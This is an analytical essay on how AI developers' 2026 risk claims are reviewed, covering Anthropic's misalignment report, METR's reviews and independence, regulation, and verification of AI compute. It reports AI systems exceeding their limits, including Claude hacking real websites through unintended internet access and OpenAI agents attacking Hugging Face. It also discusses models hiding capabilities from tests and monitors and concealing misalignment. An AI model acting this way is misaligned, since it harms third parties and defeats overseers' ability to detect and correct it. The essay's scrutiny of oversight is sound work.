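The next risk report, in August, runs to 186 pages and describes Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July. One of them, which the company uses internally and doesn't intend to release, is somewhat more capable than its strongest earlier models. The misalignment chapter is much more systematic than the earlier reports. Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour that nobody prevents, then divides the behaviour into three kinds. The first is misalignment that is already known. The second could exist but is unknown and *pervasive*; it would occur in so many situations that testers ought to have seen signs of it. The third could also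 exist but is unknown and *context-dependent*; it would occur only in conditions narrow enough for testers to have missed. For each kind, the risk is the chance that it exists, times the harm it would do, times the share of that harm that safeguards fail to stop.

Anthropic supports its risk estimate with eight claims. The doubts in the table come from Mowshowitz, who went through the claims one by one in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

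| Anthropic's claim | Mowshowitz's main doubt |
|---|---|
| 1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | The evidence comes largely from tests, which a covertly capable model might recognise |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | True of catastrophes, but there are many smaller harms |
| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Evaluation awareness could undermine the tests more than Anthropic allows |
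| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | This rests mostly on past experience |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Anthropic has been slow to notice serious problems before |
| 6. They are somewhat likely to prevent it from unknown pervasive misalignment | If nobody noticed the misalignment, probably nobody has guarded against it |
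| 7. Anthropic has considered enough kinds of threat | Ruling out eight foreseen pathways to disaster doesn't rule out others |
| 8. The risk that someone misaligned a model on purpose is low | This alone keeps the total from being "very low" |

Mowshowitz's example for the fifth claim is a faulty test environment that gave Claude unintended access to the internet 141,006 times. In three cases, Claude hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when trouble at OpenAI prompted a large review of old records. Mowshowitz still thought most of the eight claims were probably true for the models of the time, and he gave Anthropic credit for disclosing so much information it could have withheld.

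Anthropic concluded that its claims pointed to a very low risk, but rated the risk "low" to allow for uncertainty. Its human and AI reviewers could then see which claims the conclusion depended on. The most important is the first, which concerns covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to reason and act without leaving signs that a monitor would catch). Anthropic acknowledges that if its models had these capabilities, many of its other claims would fail too.

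Having three separate factors in a risk estimate gives little protection if one mistaken belief can change all of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 2 per cent chance of unknown pervasive misalignment, a 5 per cent chance that it would lead to an attempt at something catastrophic, and a 40 per cent chance that safeguards would fail to stop the attempt. The risk is then 0.04 per cent. If the model could hide well, all three figures would rise, because the tests would be less reassuring, the model would have less reason to hold back and the monitors would miss more. At 10, 20 and 90 per cent, the risk is 1.8 per cent, or 45 times as high.

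Anthropic has also had to claim less about its models' limits with each report. In October 2025, its first general claim was that Opus 4 was unreliable at tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work. By February 2026, it claimed that Opus 4.6 was limited in opaque reasoning and in carrying out complex long-term plans. In August, its first claim was only that the models probably can't do much in secret. Anthropic also lists limitations, including that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes and that relevant abilities could change suddenly as models grow.

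### October 2026: a light review under a veto

According to Mowshowitz, the trust that helps oversee Anthropic had not used its power to request an outside review when the August report appeared. METR did review the misalignment chapter. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their work "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication of the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. After Anthropic commented, the reviewers changed some wording and improved a method, but did not change their conclusions.

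The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

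This agreement is much less reassuring than the one in October 2025. A developer that has made one model safe by aligning it well may make the next one safe in the same way, but a model that is safe because it isn't yet good enough at causing harm is reassuring only until somebody improves it. Jurkovic and colleagues published their review 14 weeks after the date the report describes, and Anthropic had released a new model in the meantime.

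The reviewers disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication of the review, and the severity of their criticism suggests that Anthropic was not using the veto to protect its image. But if Anthropic had blocked the review, readers might never have known it existed. They therefore can't learn much about outside opinion of Anthropic in general by counting reviews published on such terms.

### November 2026: high access and heavy redaction

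METR's November review covers the chapter on automated research, and METR had far more information to work with. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, the units in which companies sell use of their models, and used most of them to analyse the data.

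METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but adds that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Under Anthropic's policy, a model crosses the research threshold once automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

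The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private numbers to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". Both descriptions fit 1.97, but "less than two" sounds as if the company hasn't reached a threshold.

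Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted report once its models have crossed the threshold. Anthropic itself decides whether they have crossed it, and so whether the policy requires that review.

Alongside the review, METR published a longer study of how fast Anthropic was progressing by October. METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled, based partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that this interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

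METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the overall pace has doubled, then AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. If the pace has tripled, the top of METR's range, the figure is 2.6. METR's estimates for October therefore put the effect of AI close to the threshold, but it could be well above or below it, and the team did not all agree that the pace had doubled.

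Readers can only partly check this from the published evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redacted evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

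Anthropic's reason for the redactions is hard to judge from outside. A company might keep faster research methods secret because it fears a race or because it has competitors. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, gave both reasons in a public post quoted by Brinsa, and admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR recorded the company's explanation without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

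The November review is better informed than the October one, but readers have to take more of it on trust. In October the reviewers saw little beyond one document, and Anthropic let them publish everything they wrote about it. In November they saw much more but could show readers only a small part of what had persuaded them.

### Comparing companies and testing safeguards

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the danger that AI agents working inside the companies could start operating outside the companies' control. METR tested internal models, with access to their written reasoning, and asked whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm deliberately. It wrote a private report for each company. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies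 could then approve which unpublished evidence METR made public. METR stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

Studying four companies at once has an advantage over reviewing one company's report, because the reviewer chooses the questions. Anthropic chose which eight claims to defend in August, and a reviewer who works through them may never ask about a claim that Anthropic left out.

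METR has also tested safeguards directly, in separate exercises. Its *Updates* list a three-week attempt by a staff member to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems in March 2026, and a similar exercise at OpenAI, with a Redwood Research employee, that METR published in October. Both found new vulnerabilities. As with other security tests, readers learn more from these findings than they would have if the tests had found none. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR hasn't verified this.

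### Is METR independent enough?

In September 2026 Amodei called on all leading AI companies to give outside evaluators such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access", and said that Anthropic would do so whatever the others did. The evaluators would check that a company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. A few days later, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argued that METR is not, citing concerns about independence, staffing and authority.

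Some of the evidence for the first objection comes from METR, which had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR also accepts tokens from AI companies that could be worth millions of dollars, though it refuses cash. It grew out of a research centre that Coefficient Giving supported, and it recently received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient had funded. Coefficient's main donors are investors in Anthropic, where its former chief executive, Karnofsky, now works. Gyges suspects that the RAND money was always meant for METR, but concedes that there is no proof.

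Money from other sources weakens that part of the case. METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it is unlikely to need any one company's tokens to survive. The personal ties are harder to remove, because people who know enough to assess an AI company have often worked at one, shared an office with its staff or considered joining it. During the November study, METR disclosed that a member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict checked the person's work.

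METR's record is limited evidence that its ties to Anthropic haven't biased its reviews. It has agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion all five times. Suppose the risk really was low each time, and that a strict reviewer would say so 90 per cent of the time and a lenient one 95 per cent. The strict reviewer would have a 59 per cent chance of agreeing all five times, and the lenient one 77 per cent. Five agreements are then only 1.3 times as likely from a lenient reviewer, so they hardly count for or against METR. METR's criticisms of Anthropic are more informative. A reviewer who wanted to please the company would probably not have called the company's evidence inadequate in May, or told readers in November that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that mattered. But nobody has yet seen METR tell a major client that its models are too dangerous to use, which would be a much harder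 test.

Part of the staffing objection can be checked with arithmetic. METR has told journalists that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. The November study took about 27 person-weeks to examine one question at one company. If METR examined three kinds of risk at four companies twice a year in the same depth, it would need about 14 people working full time. It could just about manage that if enough of its staff had the right skills, which Gyges doubts. But it would have few people left to design new tests or investigate incidents, and periodic studies fall well short of continuous monitoring.

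Gyges treats METR's lack of legal power as the least important of the three objections, though it may be the hardest to answer. Anthropic can ask METR to leave, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Even during the high-access study, Anthropic could decline individual requests. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so readers can't infer what the check would have found. METR notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

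In October, Anthropic acted on Amodei's pledge by announcing that it would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as its employees. Jurkovic and colleagues, who had started work before the announcement, wrote that they had not had this level of access and expected different terms in future. The new arrangement should make it easier for reviewers to know what to ask for, but Anthropic can still end the access, and the arrangement doesn't add qualified reviewers. Gyges would like METR to hire an accounting firm to publicly examine its conflicts of interest. This would cost little relative to METR's budget and would let readers judge the ties without relying on METR or its critics to describe them.

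### Publishing the evidence

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, suggests a different protection, which is for reviewers to publish their evidence so that outsiders can judge the reviewers too. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most of them are too vague to verify. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra therefore argues that outside investigators should spend less time assessing companies' arguments and more time producing their own evidence, as scientists do, and should publish as much of it as they can.

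Cotra expects three benefits. Companies would learn what their competitors do about safety in enough detail to copy it. They can rarely learn this in private, because sharing secrets with a rival is awkward and legally risky. Scientists outside the industry, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain less than company staff from faster AI development, could help set standards. And a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly reviewer, because other experts could judge the quality of the investigation.

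The last benefit matters most to a reader without expertise. In Goldman's terms, publishing the evidence lets other experts appraise the reviewer, and the novice can then see whether any of them object. Without the evidence, even a well-qualified critic of METR's November study can only say that its conclusion seems too high or too low.

Cotra acknowledges that outside review has limits. Outsiders would still have to trust that reviewers aren't lying, reviewers have limited time, and companies will insist on removing trade secrets. METR's report on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents described its methods but did not include its prompts or code. Cotra still thinks that a careful reader of the report can interpret the incident about as well as METR can.

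METR's November study, published six weeks after the essay, shows how far an investigation can fall short of this. An incident is a comparatively easy subject because investigators can describe what the agents did without revealing how to build a better model. A study of research speed is almost entirely about how to build better models faster, so its most informative evidence is also what competitors would most want. Publishing it in full might accelerate the race, which many of the people asking for transparency want to slow down.

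Two steps would partly solve this problem. A second reviewer, chosen by someone other than Anthropic, could read the same redacted material and say whether METR had interpreted it reasonably. Anthropic could also publish each redacted passage once competitors have caught up, and commit to a date in advance. Readers would get this evidence too late to judge the July models, but it would help them decide how far to trust the next review.

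### Assessors appointed by law or government

The EU's AI Act addresses the problem of revocable access by letting the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model it is evaluating, including the source code, and fine a developer that refuses. METR has no comparable power over Anthropic. The Commission also selects a scientific panel of experts who must be independent of AI developers. If the panel suspects that a model poses a risk on a European scale, it can send a formal alert, and the Commission can then evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts, including panel members, to do so.

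The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate those models, in addition to running their own tests. A developer may skip the outside evaluation only if the new model is similar to one already known to be safe enough, or if the developer has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

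The second exception is realistic because few such evaluators exist, but it makes the requirement weakest where expertise is scarcest. Legal powers don't fix this shortage, since governments recruit from the same small field. METR already gives technical assistance to the European AI Office and works with Britain's AI Security Institute. An assessor that can demand documents may therefore turn to the same people for help understanding what the documents say.

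The frontier AI law that California passed in 2025 requires less. Large developers must explain publicly how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, report how far outside evaluators were involved. They don't have to hire any, so a developer could comply by reporting that nobody outside the company took part. Readers would at least know that there had been no outside review, instead of having to guess from the company's silence.

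The federal government has chosen a more secretive method. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August that the White House had since announced its framework for evaluating such models but had not released it to the public.

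Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons could show people what to ask for and let developers train their models to pass. The government could keep the test questions secret and still publish which risks it tests for, who does the testing, how long they have and what happens when a model fails. Federal testers may well see more than METR does, and a company has strong reasons not to refuse them. But when a model passes the federal tests, the public learns only that the government was satisfied, while METR told readers that it had worked for eleven weeks, that it had taken no money, and that Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence.

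## Deciding when a critical claim is still unverified

Some critical claims remain unverified after every review. A minister who has to sign or reject a treaty this year may not know whether inspectors could catch a hidden training run. Waiting for proof is also a decision, because companies and governments keep building AI in the meantime.

### Five ways to handle an open claim

The minister can accept the claim provisionally, discount it, ask for changes that make the plan depend on it less, pay someone to verify it, or commit in stages and stop if the evidence becomes unfavorable. The best choice depends mostly on how harmful a delay would be and whether the step is reversible.

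Provisional acceptance suits steps that are easy to undo. If a company tries a new monitoring tool for a month and the tool misses most attacks, the company has lost a month. The acceptance should have an end date, since people who have worked with an assumption for a year tend to forget that nobody checked it.

Discounting a claim means assigning it a lower probability than its authors do. This takes no time or money, so it suits urgent decisions, but it matters only if the lower figure changes the choice. An official who lowers a claim from 95 per cent to 70 but still does exactly what the authors recommended has gained little.

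A redesign is most valuable when a mistake would be permanent and no check could finish in time. One example is Plan A's proposal to build each country's new data centres on foreign soil. The plan then depends less on the deal surviving and more on the threat to destroy those data centres.

Verification is worth paying for when it could be finished before the decision and could change it. *Additional research for Plan A* reports "substantial uncertainty" about hidden projects but says that more work could greatly improve the analysis, so that work is probably worth funding. In July 2026, staff of the leading companies asked for Washington's help (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Willison (2026) quotes their request for "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". A government that waits to fund such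 tools until it wants a treaty will probably get them too late, so even an official who doubts that a treaty will happen can reasonably pay for them now.

Committing in stages works well when a plan's early steps can be reversed and its faults would show before the later steps. It is often the best choice when waiting has serious drawbacks.

### An invented decision

Suppose a government is considering a plan that carries a 10 per cent chance of disaster if its verification claim is true and 40 per cent if the claim is false. The alternative is to carry on as now, which carries 25 per cent. All these numbers are invented. If *p* is the government's credence in the claim (the probability it gives to the claim being true), the plan's risk in per cent is

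10*p* + 40(1 − *p*) = 40 − 30*p*

This equals 25 when *p* is 0.5, so the plan is better whenever the government's credence is above 50 per cent. At a credence of 70 per cent, the plan's risk is 19 per cent.

Now suppose the government could run a perfect check before choosing. The claim has a 70 per cent chance of passing. If it passes, the government adopts the plan and faces a 10 per cent risk. Otherwise it keeps the alternative and faces a 25 per cent risk. The overall risk is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 25, or 14.5 per cent. The check therefore lowers the risk by 4.5 percentage points, minus any risk the delay adds.

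A perfect check would be worth more to a government that was less sure. It is worth 7.5 points at 50 per cent credence but only 0.75 at 95 per cent. Bickel's *Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information* cites a related result from 1982 that, under certain assumptions, perfect information is worth most to someone who is indifferent between accepting and rejecting.

Real checks make mistakes. Hunink, in *To Test or Not to Test II*, a lesson on medical decisions, teaches that the value of an imperfect test depends on what its false positives and false negatives lead to. In this example, the two mistakes cost the same. Rejecting a true claim means facing a 25 per cent risk when 10 was available, and passing a false one means facing 40 when 25 was available. But at 70 per cent credence the claim is more likely to be true, so wrongly rejecting true claims does more damage overall. The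 value of a check in percentage points is

4.5 × (share of false claims it catches) − 10.5 × (share of true claims it rejects)

or zero, if that comes out negative.

| Check | False claims it catches | True claims it rejects | Risk after checking | Worth in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 14.5% | 4.5 |
| Good | 80% | 10% | 16.5% | 2.6 |
| Too strict | 100% | 40% | 18.7% | 0.3 |
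| Weak | 40% | 20% | 19% | 0 |

The weak check is worth nothing because the government should adopt the plan whatever the result. If the claim failed the check, credence would fall from 70 per cent to 54, which is still high enough to adopt the plan. It is worth asking what result would change the decision before paying for any check.

A slow check can also add more risk than it removes. If each month of waiting adds half a point of risk, the perfect check stops being worthwhile after nine months and the good one after about five. The offer may also lapse if the other country withdraws during the check, which would leave only the alternative. Given that possibility, the perfect check is worth running if the chance of withdrawal is below 43 per cent, and the good check if it is below 30.

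Amodei objects to thinking of AI as a throw of dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because builders and governments can change the risk. The people writing this plan can change its risk too. Suppose they add a safeguard that raises the risk from 10 to 12 per cent if the claim is true, but lowers it from 40 to 28 per cent if the claim is false. At 70 per cent credence in the claim, the overall risk is now 16.8 per cent, almost as low as with the good check, and nobody has to wait. The revised plan is also less risky than the alternative at any credence above about 19 per cent, so people who disagree strongly about the claim can agree to adopt it.

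The credence of 70 per cent is itself a guess, but the government doesn't need to know it exactly. At 60 per cent the original plan's risk is 22 per cent, and at 80 per cent it is 16 per cent, both lower than the alternative's. The arithmetic covers only the risk of disaster and leaves out other considerations, such as the plan's cost and any benefits it delays.

### Committing in stages

The government could also start the plan now and run the perfect check during the first year. Suppose a fifth of each option's risk falls in that year. If the claim is false, the government has already taken on 8 points of risk by the time it switches to the alternative. It then takes on four fifths of the alternative's risk, another 20 points. The overall risk is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 28, or 15.4 per cent. Starting now is better than waiting for the check if the delay would add more than 0.9 points of risk.

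That assumes the government can switch. The figure would be 17.2 per cent if it had only an even chance of switching, and 19 per cent, the same as with no check, if it couldn't switch at all.

Testing in stages also fails if the fault stays hidden. In the podcast interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo warned that a capable, misaligned AI might conceal its misalignment until it no longer needed to, so it could pass the test at every stage. A faulty power meter usually gives wrong readings even in a small trial. So developers can reasonably test monitoring equipment in stages, but with a model that might be deceptive, they also need to limit what it could do if the earlier tests were wrong.

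Amodei has suggested an order for international agreements, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require testing before release, and a still harder one would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Inspectors could learn from the easier agreements before governments had to rely on their inspections for the hardest. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that a pact could work without trust if it included shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

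Anthropic took a small step of this kind on its own in November 2026. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei said the wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh's *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, so investors apparently didn't expect the wait to cost much.

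In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic's offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI starts rapidly improving itself. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, whereas six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. Older models could also continue the research during each wait.

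A longer waiting period would be better, but any waiting period is a condition for stopping only if some test result would extend it. The commitment Häggström quotes doesn't specify such a result. Anthropic could say what it will test, what score would extend the wait, who outside the company will see the score and how long the extension will last. Outside enforcement would also help, since Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to pause when keeping it was about to become expensive.

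### Who has to prove what

Aviation and nuclear regulators put the burden of proof on whoever wants to take the dangerous step. A manufacturer has to show that a new airliner meets safety standards before it carries passengers, and a company has to make a safety case before it runs a reactor. If a critical claim is still unverified, the regulator withholds approval. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, told the Associated Press that people tolerate significant AI failures but not airliner crashes.

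Parts of the AI industry now support a similar rule. In June 2026, Amodei called for stronger regulation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wants mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic responded that its own safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause.

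The strongest reason to put the burden of proof on developers is that they have the most information and the most to gain. If ignorance counted in their favour, they would have a reason not to run the tests.

Alexander defends a different standard. In Astral Codex Ten he describes Plan A as a "floor". When a politician proposes a data-centre ban or weaker safety rules, he says, people should ask whether the politician has a vision of where AI is going and whether that vision is as good as Plan A. Kokotajlo also compares the plan with its alternatives. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if governments adopt Plan A, and likens that to "playing Russian roulette with everyone", but he thinks every alternative is worse. No aviation regulator would approve those odds, but if he is right about the alternatives, rejecting the plan would make a catastrophe more likely.

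Under the burden-of-proof rule, a company that plans to proceed, for example by training a much more capable model, has to wait until it can show that the model will be safe. That protects people if the rule binds every developer, but if it binds only one, the others continue. According to an analysis from Fudan University, the pause Anthropic has proposed therefore depends on laboratories in several countries stopping together under verification.

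Under the comparative rule, the company compares its own careful model with a rival's careless one and goes ahead. One Anthropic executive reasoned this way in February, saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. But every company can make that comparison, so they may all proceed even if they would all rather stop. A government that can regulate all of them can consider a better alternative, in which everyone waits.

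A treaty to stop AI development also depends on critical claims, such as that nobody is running a hidden project, even though supporters of the burden-of-proof rule usually treat stopping as the safe default. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists an "asymmetric burden of proof" among the difficulties of checking negative claims. Inspectors could check a hundred innocent buildings without proving that a country is honest, because one secret data centre elsewhere would be enough to prove that it is cheating. The treaty's supporters would fail if they had to rule out a hidden project, and its opponents couldn't show that racing ahead is safe either. The rule is then no help in choosing between them until someone decides which course counts as the default.

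Alexander points out that during a very long stop, humanity would still face nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other threats that AI might help to prevent. He thinks this is a reason to delay for decades rather than centuries.

The comparative rule can be used to weigh such dangers against those of a race, but the answer depends on disputed probabilities. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter gave a 98 per cent chance of extinction or loss of human control if the major laboratories continue roughly as they have. For that person, a ban is worth trying even if inspections are unreliable. Someone who puts the risk of continuing at 2 per cent could reject the same ban because it might lead to a war.

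A detailed plan can also win a comparison just because the alternatives are vague. Plan A's supplements include a "Plan S", in which governments stop for much longer. One author said that it might even be better than Plan A, but also that the alternative scenarios got less detail and "trailed off" without a definite ending. In *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a defender of Plan A asks a critic to sketch a better plan. That is a fair request, but a critic's failure to produce one in a comment thread is very weak evidence that none exists.

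The two rules seem best suited to different decisions. A government whose options are all dangerous has to compare them, so it should estimate the risk of each with similar care. A regulator that can stop every developer should demand proof before any of them takes an irreversible step. Plan A already combines the rules this way. Its case for the deal is comparative, but Alexander says that if the trusted AIs of 2040 needed until 2100 to be sure that superintelligence was safe, people should give them until then.

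### What to ask the authors for

A reader who is told that verification equipment is nearly ready should ask for a prototype running on real AI chips. Amodo, a hardware company, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building one on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The prototype will use network taps, which copy the traffic between machines, and will rerun some of the work to see whether the results match.

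*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, explains how a larger system might protect secrets. The taps would send the other country only hashes, which are short codes that identify data without revealing it. The data centre would keep the full records. Inspectors could later pick some hashes at random, and the data centre would have to put the matching records into a sealed computer that would report only whether they complied with the rules.

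Random samples can catch a large violation even if they cover very little. If inspectors check one job in 10,000 and a cheat runs 30,000 forbidden jobs, the chance that they miss all of them is about 5 per cent. The draft's author wants the equipment to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent, and to take weeks or months to install. These are targets, and the author expects critics to find faults on paper before the design is ready to be attacked in a laboratory. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) also says that verification methods differ in maturity and need more research and testing. A reader therefore needs to know which parts exist now and what they have measured.

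Adversarial tests show more than demonstrations. Amodo describes an adversarial test at Lucid Computing, a start-up that has fitted monitoring equipment to servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team attacks the equipment, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. Those terms are worth asking for in any test. It is also worth asking how long the attackers had and whether they knew the design, because a real adversary could practise on a copy.

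The results should report false alarms. A mismatch could come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flips one bit. Under the draft, inspectors would screen millions of jobs a day. At one million a day, an error rate of one in ten million would produce a false alarm about every ten days, and an agreement between two suspicious governments might not survive many. Authors should be able to say how the two sides would investigate an alarm and who would determine its cause.

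Rivals can also test equipment together. In 1988, during the Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. A 1974 treaty between the two countries limiting the size of such tests came into force in 1990. A joint trial on a few hundred AI chips would provide better evidence about inspections than another feasibility study.

A milestone needs a date and a measurement, but it should also have a consequence. For example, the authors might commit to giving an outside team four weeks, ending by June 2027, to hide forbidden jobs from the monitor. If more than 1 per cent of those jobs go undetected, the authors would withdraw their estimate that the equipment could be ready by 2028. They should also say who will announce the result.

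Finally, a reader should ask who reviewed each critical claim, what they saw and whether they agreed. The working draft thanks Aaron Scher, Mauricio Baker and Jonathan Ng for comments on an earlier version. From this, a reader knows whom to ask, but not whether any of them thinks the system would work. Offshore wind provides a more formal model. Following US federal rules, Atlantic Shores' *Project 1 Certified Verification Agent Nomination* (2022) names Bureau Veritas as the developer's verification agent and attaches a 70-page plan of what the firm would check.

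A developer that chooses its own evaluator can choose a lenient one. Under Anthropic's proposed rules, evaluators would therefore be rated and assigned to companies, and each company would need at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Evaluators also need more than answers to set questions. A friend of Cotra's, quoted in Planned Obsolescence, compared METR's questionnaire to auditing a building's security by asking whether anyone knows of an unlocked door, without seeing the blueprints.

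Authors who don't yet have any of this evidence can still say how much the first decisive test would cost, how long it would take and how often its result would be wrong. Readers can use those figures to work out whether the test is worth waiting for.
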